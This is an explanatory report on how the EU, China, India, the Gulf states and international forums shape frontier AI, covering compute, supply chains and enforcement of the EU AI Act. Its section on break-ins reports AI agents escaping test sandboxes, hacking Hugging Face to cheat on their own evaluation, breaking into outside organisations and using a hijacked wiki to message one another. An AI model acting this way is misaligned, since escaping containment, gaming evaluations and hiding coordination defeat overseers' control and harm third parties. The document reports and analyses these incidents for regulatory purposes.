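# How the EU, the UN, China, India, the Gulf states and international forums shape frontier AI

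## Where frontier AI is built and where outsiders can affect it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. It is a very large mathematical function. Its developer trains it by running it on huge quantities of text, code and images and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to reduce its errors. Because a single model can write software, draft a contract and plan an experiment, EU law classifies it as a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products.

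Most general-purpose AI (GPAI) models are well below the frontier. Legislators who want to distinguish frontier models do so by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes that models above 10²⁵ pose "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. South Korea uses 10²⁶ and adds two further tests, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations carries extra duties in the EU but no comparable ones in South Korea.

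The American developers at the front in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The leading Chinese ones include Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Tencent. On the ranking site Arena, where users vote blind between two answers, Google, Meta and Anthropic filled the general top ten in the week to 22 November, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came 22nd. The gap is smaller than it sounds: Kimi K3 trailed the leader by 39 points, and on the usual formula for such scores that means voters would prefer the leader about 56 times in 100. (Arena measures what users like, which is only loosely what a model can do.)

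El Periódico's *Quién es quién en la carrera por el dominio de la inteligencia* (2026) lists thirteen leading model makers, of which six are American, six Chinese and one European. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere train general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues place both below the 10²⁶ compute threshold, based on estimates.

So a foreign government faces many companies but only two home states. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up squared market shares so that a monopoly scores 10,000. Frontier model production scored around 490 by developer in 2025, which indicates a very fragmented market. By country, it scored about 2,977 in 2023 and about 5,539 in 2026, although the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models.

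### From money to users

Building a frontier model starts with capital. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) put this year's spending on computing clusters at roughly $670 billion for the biggest American technology companies, about 2 percent of US GDP, and almost $1 trillion worldwide. The Gulf states are the outsiders that can affect this stage, because they offer developers investment.

The money buys chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, but making them depends on companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced circuits. According to Akimitsu, Taiwan does 92 percent of leading-edge logic fabrication, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, does about 90 percent of the packaging that joins logic to memory. Two Korean firms and one American firm make all the high-bandwidth memory. Earlier in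 the supply chain, China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need.

This kind of hold gives a supplier leverage through refusing to sell, and hardly any through raising prices. If an input accounts for 0.1 percent of a product's cost, a 10 percent rise in its price adds only 0.01 percent to that cost. Gallium makes up a negligible share of a chip's cost, so a higher price barely matters, but a manufacturer with no gallium cannot make the chip. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

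Building frontier AI also requires electricity and sites. A typical new American power plant waits about five years for a grid connection, according to Akimitsu, and roughly 2,600 gigawatts of planned capacity are in the queue. The Gulf states have leverage here too, because they can offer power and land while American developers wait.

Training determines what a model can do, and it happens inside the company, on chips the company owns or rents. China's government has direct power over training by Chinese firms. The EU can influence training by firms from any country, but only if they serve the European market, where it places duties on developers.

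The developer tests the model before release, and often after it, for weak safeguards and for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The best-known outside tester is Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up for such tests. Schwab and colleagues found a comparable institute or evaluation body in eleven of the jurisdictions in their sample.

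A company can release a model by keeping its weights (the trained parameters) on its own servers and selling access, or by publishing them. Anyone can download, run and modify a model with published weights, called an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it once the copies are out. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises GPAI providers, can restrict a model's availability in Europe or order its withdrawal. Chinese developers influence release by supplying open-weight alternatives. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports a Stanford analysis in which they accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, against 15.8 percent for American developers.

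Most governments have some influence over how AI is used, or deployed, and India has more than most because its market is very large. A state can tell its own banks, hospitals, schools and online platforms what they may do with a model, whoever built it, and this is mostly what states have done. Of the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues catalogued, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome.

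### Who has the compute

Compute, the computing power that trains and runs models, is the best single indicator of where the work happens. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records and Chinese production data, that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China, and the remaining 18 percent or so in other countries.

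The American share is growing. It was 60 to 63 percent in 2022–2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures cited in the investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. China received 18 percent of the chips by number, but its chips were weaker. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), puts the two countries' combined share higher, at 90 percent, but it measures the power needed for frontier AI, while Epoch counts AI chips for any purpose.

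China's figure is the least certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese firms have the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, including machines they rent abroad, but the estimate is reliable only to within a factor of ten. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million, which would make China's share about a sixth. That share is rough because the two reports use different dates and methods, but it suggests that counting chips by location understates the computing power Chinese developers can use.

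The location of AI compute is also a poor guide to who controls it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers train on chips they do not own. A country can therefore host a large data centre and have no say over the models inside it, beyond what it can get in exchange for land, permits and power.

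### Why outsiders cannot license training

Most of the actors in the stages above are middle powers, here meaning states or blocs that host no frontier developer but have a market, resources or rules that developers must take into account. Britain fits awkwardly because Google DeepMind has its head office in London, though its parent company is American. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, prefers the term "technological swing states" for those with their own technology and enough diplomatic room to mediate between the United States and China. That group is smaller than the one defined here, which also includes Kenya and Nigeria. Both are drafting some of the most demanding duties on developers in Schwab and colleagues' sample.

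These governments all have to deal with companies they "cannot license or tax", as Schwab and colleagues put it. A licence works because a state first forbids an activity and then permits it on conditions. To enforce the ban, the state needs something it can act on, such as a building that inspectors can enter, a permit that officials can withhold, or a director whom a court can summon. Brazil has none of these for a training run that a Californian company carries out in Texas, so a Brazilian law against the run would have no effect.

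An outside government can still make other things, most obviously market access, depend on how a training run went. For example, it can let a company sell only if the company has assessed its model's risks. The company then weighs the cost of compliance against the customers it would lose. A state that supplies machines, money or electricity can also withhold them without the developer's consent, though this stops a project more easily than it makes one safer.

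Testing depends on cooperation between governments and companies. A government offers expertise that the company lacks, for instance on weapons, and learns what the model can do, but the company can end the arrangement unless a law requires it. Governments can also demand information, such as reports of serious incidents, which customers and other regulators may then act on. Among the twenty jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' study, only the EU imposes a binding duty of this kind on model providers. Governments can also agree on norms, at a summit or in a treaty, so that a developer who ignores them at least has to explain why.

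Influencing frontier AI is harder for a government that needs the product. Nearly every state outside the United States and China gets frontier AI through foreign cloud services and programming interfaces. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how American export controls showed in June 2026 that this access can be revoked. Businesses that used the affected models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same time as everyone else. A country that has just lost access to a model is less convincing when it threatens to shut one out of its market.

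### What counts as influence

Rules are either binding law, which carries legal penalties, or soft law, which covers guidance, pledges, voluntary codes and national strategies. Middle powers mostly produce soft law. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, connects this to the concentrated and largely foreign private power they face. Only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those.

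It would be convenient if one could stop there and treat the binding 22 percent as the part that matters. But legal form is a poor guide to behaviour. Japan has no binding instrument in the sample at all, yet a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies read a ministry's guidance as an order. In the United Arab Emirates a bank that ignores the central bank's "guidance" on AI risks its licence. The opposite case, a statute that nobody enforces, is just as easy to imagine. So the evidence has to be about what companies do, and it comes in four levels:

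1. *Existence.* A rule or forum exists.
2. *Commitment.* A company commits to something.
3. *Conduct.* The company's conduct changes: it runs a test, files a report, delays a launch.
4. *Model.* The model itself changes, or the decision to train it does.

These are levels of evidence, and a case need not go through all of them. For example, a country that cuts off a chip supply may change a training plan even if no company has promised anything.

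When a company's commitments, conduct or models appear to respond to a foreign government, there is also the question of whether the company would have done the same anyway. Companies have plenty of other reasons to behave well, or to appear to. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote an essay calling for outside evaluators to have "employee-like access" to AI companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied on X that his company would do the same, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. The visible prompt for Altman's commitment was a rival's essay, not a foreign government.

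Suppose an American developer attends a summit abroad in May and signs a pledge to publish a safety policy, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The developer publishes the policy in November. Did the summit cause it to do so?

If a company publishes a policy after signing a summit pledge, the timing does not prove that the pledge caused it. Neither does a preface thanking the host government, which is easy to write. A draft may already have been circulating before the pledge, two competitors may have published theirs while large customers were asking for one, or a domestic law may have been about to require the same thing. Records or testimony that the company had no such plan before the summit talks began would be better evidence. If similar companies that did not sign also published nothing, that would suggest the pledge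 mattered, though companies that sign may have been keener to begin with. It would also help to find a clause in the policy that matches the pledge and that no customer, competitor or American legislator had asked for.

Even then, this proves only an effect on what the company publishes. To show an effect on the model, one would need a case where the policy led the company to retrain a model or hold it back after a bad test result, when it would otherwise have released it. If a policy has never stopped anything, outsiders can't tell whether it is working and nothing dangerous has turned up yet, or whether it is only for show.

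Suppose the summit pledge and an American law would each have been enough to get the policy published. The company would still have published if either were removed, so by the counterfactual test neither had any effect, which cannot be right. It makes more sense to ask whether the foreign pledge added an earlier date, a stricter clause, or a reason to keep the policy if the American law no longer applies. A simple before-and-after comparison can also miss a rule's effect, because a company that expects the rule may change its conduct before it exists. If the draft was finished in March, the summit can have supplied at most a deadline.

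## EU law: duties on developers who serve the European market

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the most direct attempt by any government to use its market to regulate training runs in other countries. Its duties for companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, so the duties have applied for sixteen months but have been enforceable for only four.

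### Which models the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform. This is hard to apply to an actual model, so the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The duties depend on the developer "placing" the model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time in the course of business. Selling access through a programming interface and publishing the weights free of charge both count.

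Developers of models with systemic risk have stricter duties. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can change that threshold, but Schwab and colleagues still reported it in 2026, and the amendments of July 2026 dealt mostly with other parts of the Act.

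Outsiders can estimate training compute by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The 6 comes from the work done per parameter for each token: about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four when the training program works back through the model to correct it. For 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

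6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

That is 3.6 times the threshold. With the same training data, a model would cross the line at about 111 billion parameters.

The formula counts only the parameters that a model uses for each token, which in many recent models is a small fraction of the total. A very capable model can therefore avoid the presumption. For example, a model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion per token needs about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. This is well below the threshold, although the model is two and a half times as large as the one in the first example.

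In such a case, the Commission can itself designate the model, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The criteria for designation include the size of the training data and the number of registered users. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the stricter duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

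A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will (Article 52). Companies reserve computing power long before a large training run, so they usually know in advance. The notification can therefore be due while the model is still in training, which matters for the legal dispute described below.

### What developers owe

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. The summary follows a Commission template that asks for the main data collections, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* by Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). Developers who release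 a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it (Article 54). This gives regulators a contact who must respond to them, which removes one of the obstacles to regulating a company that is abroad, along with its computers.

Article 55 adds duties for developers of systemic-risk models. They must test their models, including by deliberately attacking them, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and protect the models and the machines that run them against theft and intrusion. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks: a model could help cause a chemical, biological, radiological or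 nuclear disaster, escape human control, carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, or undermine their fundamental rights.

The Act sets no test score above which a developer must stop training, and it does not list safeguards that would satisfy the AI Office. This leaves much to interpretation, and the Code of Practice is meant to supply the missing detail.

### The Code of Practice

The Code, published in July 2025, has three chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. A signatory to that chapter writes a safety framework and sends the AI Office a report on each such model before release. After a serious incident, it also reassesses the risks and adds safeguards if the risks are no longer acceptable. Article 55 requires reporting without undue delay but sets no fixed deadline. The Code allows five days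 for reporting a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's entire General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign.

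Although Meta refused to sign the Code, it has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as Google, which signed, and must show in some other way that it meets them. A signatory that breaks a promise in the Code has not automatically broken the law, since the Commission would still have to prove a breach of the Act. Signing also does not create a legal presumption that the company complies. It gives the company a ready-made way to demonstrate compliance and lets the regulator know what to expect. The Commission can also take the company's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

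Still, Meta's refusal to sign the Code is weak evidence that the company expected it to be burdensome. Otherwise Meta would have had little reason to refuse, unless it wanted to make a political point.

### What the Commission can do to a developer

During the first year, the AI Office only helped providers comply. In an announcement carried by EUbusiness, the Commission promised to work closely with providers, especially those who followed the Code. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to compel providers to comply.

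The European Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under *Article 91*, each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Companies that provide general-purpose models must reply, even though the AI Office headed its first requests "Simple request for information". Companies may ignore "simple" requests about some other kinds of AI product, but Article 91 has no such exception for general-purpose models.

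If documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. Under the European Commission's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 (2026), access can include the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and "all levels of access granted to employees". The Commission can make the developer switch off its logging so that the company cannot see which tests the evaluators run. It can also appoint outside experts, after considering whether they have had contracts with any developer in the previous twelve months. Dario Amodei called in September for evaluators to have "employee-like access", which EU law had formally provided for since the summer.

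Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with a particular duty or reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn from the EU market or recalled. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds on first examination that the developer has broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage. These orders do little about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

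Then there are fines. The ceiling is the higher of €15 million and 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, as WSGR Data Advisor (2026) summarises it. (The 7 percent that some news reports mention is for prohibited uses of AI, which are a separate matter.) A company with a turnover of €30 billion could pay up to

0.03 × €30 billion = €900 million.

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. A fine of €900 million would be large but not unusual for the Commission, which in July announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act.

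A big developer would probably lose more from a ban on its model in the EU than from a fine. If the same company earned a fifth of its turnover, €6 billion a year, in the EU, eight weeks off the market would cost it about €920 million in sales, slightly more than the maximum fine, and a ban can last longer. But a ban also takes the model away from European customers, which makes the threat of a ban harder to carry out than the threat of a fine.

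Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission must impose the fine within five years of the conduct. Each new investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744), in force since 27 July. The amendment delayed parts of the Act but gave frontier developers no reprieve. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, the postponed rules were mainly those for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or policing, or built into regulated products.

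| Rules | Apply from | Effect of the Omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | None |
| Commission's enforcement powers over them | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | None |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from August 2026 |
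| High-risk AI in products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Postponed from August 2027 |

Companies whose systems were already generating text, images, audio or video also got until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output. The Omnibus made the Act stricter in one respect by banning, from the same date, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

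The 2027 deadline for older models matters little at the frontier, where developers replace their best models every few months. It matters more for models from 2024 or early 2025 that are still running inside other companies' products.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on Monday 24 August 2026. Mätzler gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and Mätzler's firm had reason to know, since it acts as the EU representative of general-purpose model providers. A law-firm note on Mondaq says 29 August, but this cannot be right, because Borak (2026) was already covering the story on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, also told reporters that the Commission had used the new powers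 "this week" (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of Saturday 29 August, which may explain the mistake.

According to the same note, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright alone. But AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission said on 1 September it had written to more than 30 companies in total, mostly about safety and copyright. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports Virkkunen's breakdown: about ten companies with the most advanced models got questions about safety, and about twenty got questions about copyright and training data. Virkkunen also confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

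The safety questions covered security, testing by outsiders and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission also sent guidance on how an external evaluation should work, which goes a little beyond asking for information because it shows the companies what sort of answer the AI Office would like.

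The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a training-data summary and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Some may not yet have had to publish one, since developers have until 2027 to do so for models released before August 2025. But for newer models the summary was the simplest of the Act's duties, and a year after that duty took effect the Commission still had to follow up with about twenty companies.

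Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, says the rules have already made AI providers hand over information, but he would give no details (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). That is a small change in what companies do. There is no public sign yet that a request has led a developer to alter a model or delay a release.

### The break-ins

In mid-July 2026 an AI agent (a program in which a model carries out tasks on a computer by itself) escaped from a secure test environment at OpenAI. The agent ran on two of the company's models, including its flagship, Sol. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, it used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. It then hacked the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to cheat on its own evaluation.

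On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to keep the models away from real systems. Commission officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew.

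OpenAI's record on reporting is mixed, though. In May its models had escaped from another test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not file the report the Act required (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

In a third episode, outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there, using the site to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and filed an incident report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Regnier would not say when the report arrived.

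The wiki report is some of the better evidence that the Act affects conduct. Fortune (2026) found no American legislation that required OpenAI to disclose such an incident, so domestic law does not explain why the company wrote to a regulator about it. Regnier also said that a report has to be precise about the measures the company plans to take, which a blog post does not. But OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before saying anything, and the date of the report is missing, so it is unclear whether it reached Brussels before or after the researchers went public. If it arrived afterward, the Act only added a formal report to a disclosure that other people had forced.

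Both companies also voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the break-ins. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) broke the news on 14 October that the EU was investigating them. According to Constantin's account of that report, the AI Office had found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Bloomberg reported that the October questions asked for more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. It also reported, on 4 December, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Its sources expected this in December, or in January if the decision slipped. Officially, the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

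These would be the first formal proceedings against frontier developers under the rules for general-purpose AI. They would also require an answer to a question the drafters left open.

### Does the Act reach a model that is still in testing?

The case against the Commission starts with Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. All the break-ins happened during tests, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face hack was an internal research model that it never released. The argument is that the exemption for testing also covers tests that go wrong.

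Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a product enters the market. Product laws usually don't cover prototypes. Four members of the European Parliament read the exemption similarly and complain that it leaves Europeans unprotected. One of them, Brando Benifei, was a lead negotiator of the Act, which makes his reading awkward for the Commission. But the four were also arguing for new liability rules, and a gap in the existing law supports that argument.

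The Commission disagrees, but its representatives have not all given the same reason. It told Soares that the duties on advanced models run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Regnier made the narrower claim that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* was narrower still, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as with Hugging Face.

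A developer's day-to-day duties depend on which of these positions is correct. Under the first, a developer with a badly secured test environment is already in breach, even if nothing ever escapes, while under the last it is in breach only once something does.

The first position has better support in the text than its critics allow. Article 55 tells developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. The word "development" would seem to add nothing if the duty covered only what happens after release. The notification rule also supports this position, since it can apply before training has finished.

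The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, in order to gather data. OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to keep their models inside the test environment, so a court could easily decide that an accidental escape does not meet this definition, even if the test ended inside Hugging Face's servers.

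One reading gives effect to both articles. Article 55 would cover the development of any model that a company puts on the EU market, making the company responsible for how it built and tested that model. Article 2(8) would protect research models that are never released. On that reading, the Commission has a reasonable case over any model involved in the break-ins that was on sale in the EU, which may include Sol, but a weak one over OpenAI's unreleased model.

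The Commission could also focus on the company rather than the escaped model. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell advanced models in Europe and owe Article 55 duties for them. Bloomberg's sources described the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. A company's failure to contain a model during testing is some evidence of how well it assesses and secures its other systems, including the models it sells. This looks like the Commission's best option because it does not depend on whether the escaped model was ever a product.

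The companies could also argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from before 2 August 2026, when its power to fine took effect. The Hugging Face hack and the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July all happened after the duties began to apply but before that date.

Even if the Commission wins, it still has to decide what to order. Its strongest powers are poorly suited to this situation, because it cannot recall a model from a market the model never entered. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company facing a restriction can simply say it has shut the model down and switched to another. Pandit suggests specifying which safeguards the AI Office could require, perhaps including cutting off the model's internet access until the company has fixed the safety problem. Such an order would achieve much more than any request for information has, because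 it would change how an American laboratory runs its tests.

If the Commission loses, a developer could keep its strongest model for its own staff and have no duties under the Act for that model. The Act would then not cover models when their developers know least about them.

### Thirty-six people

The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to Stan, though other counts are slightly higher. A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 people, with 38 in its safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that more than 40 of the office's more than 140 staff worked in AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described an expansion by 38 people as though it were under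 way, but Soares found that the posts were only proposed and depended on the 2027 budget.

Thirty-six people for about ten frontier developers is three or four people per developer. The small staff matters less for requests for information, because the company has to write the documents and is responsible for errors in them, and one competent official can read what fifty engineers had to produce. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate its people on the few providers with the most capable models. The safety requests in August roughly followed that approach.

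Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities takes specialists in several fields, computing power and time, and the developer may release its next model before the evaluators finish. The Commission plans to buy in some of this evaluation capacity. It says it can draw up a standing list of independent experts, has appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as lead scientific adviser, and included a lot for evaluating agents in its call for tenders on AI safety. So far, it has not announced any use of its power to compel access to a model.

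Before August, the Commission had to rely on developers to cooperate voluntarily. By May, OpenAI had offered access to one of its models, but talks with Anthropic had not got that far, KFGO reported. It then took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos, after American export-control orders, and an EU official acknowledged to The New Indian Express that this could happen again. The new powers help when a company is reluctant to share a model, but much less when its own government has told it not to.

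The AI Office also depends on others to notice trouble. Outside researchers found the German wiki, which both OpenAI's monitoring and the AI Office had missed. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers. This may be more useful than several additional inspectors, since those people see what happens inside the test environments.

Even with more staff, the Commission might not be willing to use its powers. The same EU official admitted that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe relies so much on their technology. The Commission does sometimes act against them, as it did when it fined Google €890 million, but that was under a law whose reach nobody seriously disputed. Action against OpenAI and Anthropic would rely on a contested reading of the Act.

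## Whether European and other foreign rules change models and products worldwide

The AI Act binds developers only if they serve the European market. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* reports that EU policymakers nonetheless meant it as a blueprint for governing AI worldwide and relied on the "Brussels effect" to spread it. The law professor Anu Bradford coined that term in 2012 for the way EU rules end up applying outside the EU without a treaty.

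EU rules can spread abroad in two ways. A company may apply a rule everywhere because one product is cheaper to run than two, or another government may copy the rule into its own law. Either can happen without the other. People in Brazil could get a model with European safeguards without Brazil passing any law, and companies could ignore a Brazilian law that copied the EU's AI Act word for word.

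### Can a company comply only in Europe?

The best-known case of the Brussels effect is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. Once firms had rebuilt the systems that collect, store and process personal data, they had no economic reason to keep weaker ones running elsewhere.

AI may not follow this pattern. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes a compliance team at a frontier developer that must choose between writing documents for Europe alone and writing ones that regulators elsewhere could also accept. The model is the same either way. A developer can give European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the bare minimum, and the second set of documents costs little because the main expense is training the model. Schwab and colleagues, who credit the argument to Christoph, call AI compliance "divisible" for this reason.

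Suppose that preparing separate documents for Europe costs a developer €3 million a year, and that giving the same documents to everyone would cost it €10 million, mostly because American plaintiffs' lawyers could use them. The developer will keep two sets. Now suppose that a rule requires the model to refuse certain questions about viruses. Training, testing and running a second version would cost €40 million, while refusing those questions everywhere would lose €15 million in sales. The developer will sell the European version worldwide.

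Iradukunda (2025), whom Schwab and colleagues cite for the opposing view, thinks the Code of Practice resembles the virus example because its safety measures apply to the whole model rather than to the products that other companies build from it. Customising a model for each market is so expensive that Iradukunda expects the Code to become the worldwide baseline, at least for the companies that signed it.

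Who is right depends on the duty:

| Duty | Can a developer confine it to Europe? |
| --- | --- |
| Writing documents and incident reports | Yes, at little cost |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | No, if it sells the same model elsewhere |
| Protecting the weights against theft | Hardly, since a copy stolen in Texas is the same model |
| Training the model to refuse requests | Only by making a second version |
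| Filtering questions and answers | Yes, with a switch that depends on the user's location |

Filters are the weak point in Iradukunda's argument. A filter is a separate program that reads questions or answers and blocks some of them, and the Code accepts filters as a safeguard. A company can turn one off for users in Ohio without changing the model. Testing carries over to other countries much more easily, because a developer that has tested a model for Europe has also tested the one it sells in Japan. But a test only produces information, and EU law does not oblige the developer to act on it for Japanese customers.

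To shape a model, a rule must also be clear before training starts. In September 2026, the London law firm Slaughter and May (2026) found that many of the issues that matter most to providers were still unclear. Companies fill such gaps with their own interpretations, and Schwab and colleagues warn that the resulting compliance systems are expensive to unify later.

*Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, an academic article written before anyone could measure the EU AI Act's effects, concludes from the AI market and the Act's contents that the idea of a Brussels effect may overestimate the Act's global impact. There is now some evidence to compare with that forecast.

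### Safety frameworks before and after the Code

The Code requires signatories to write a safety framework, but most developers already had one before July 2025. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft followed by February 2025, the deadline they had pledged to meet at the Seoul summit. Drafts of the Code were already circulating by then and may have influenced the wording. But the Code was clearly not Meta's reason for having a framework, since Meta later refused to sign it.

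The Code could still have changed what the frameworks contain. In September 2025, two months after the Code appeared, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to the dangers it tracks, meaning that a model might become good enough at changing people's beliefs and behaviour to cause severe harm. The Code uses the same phrase for one of the four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess. The shared wording hints that the Code influenced the addition, though Google DeepMind said it built on its own research into manipulation. OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025 and did not immediately restore it after signing the Code that summer.

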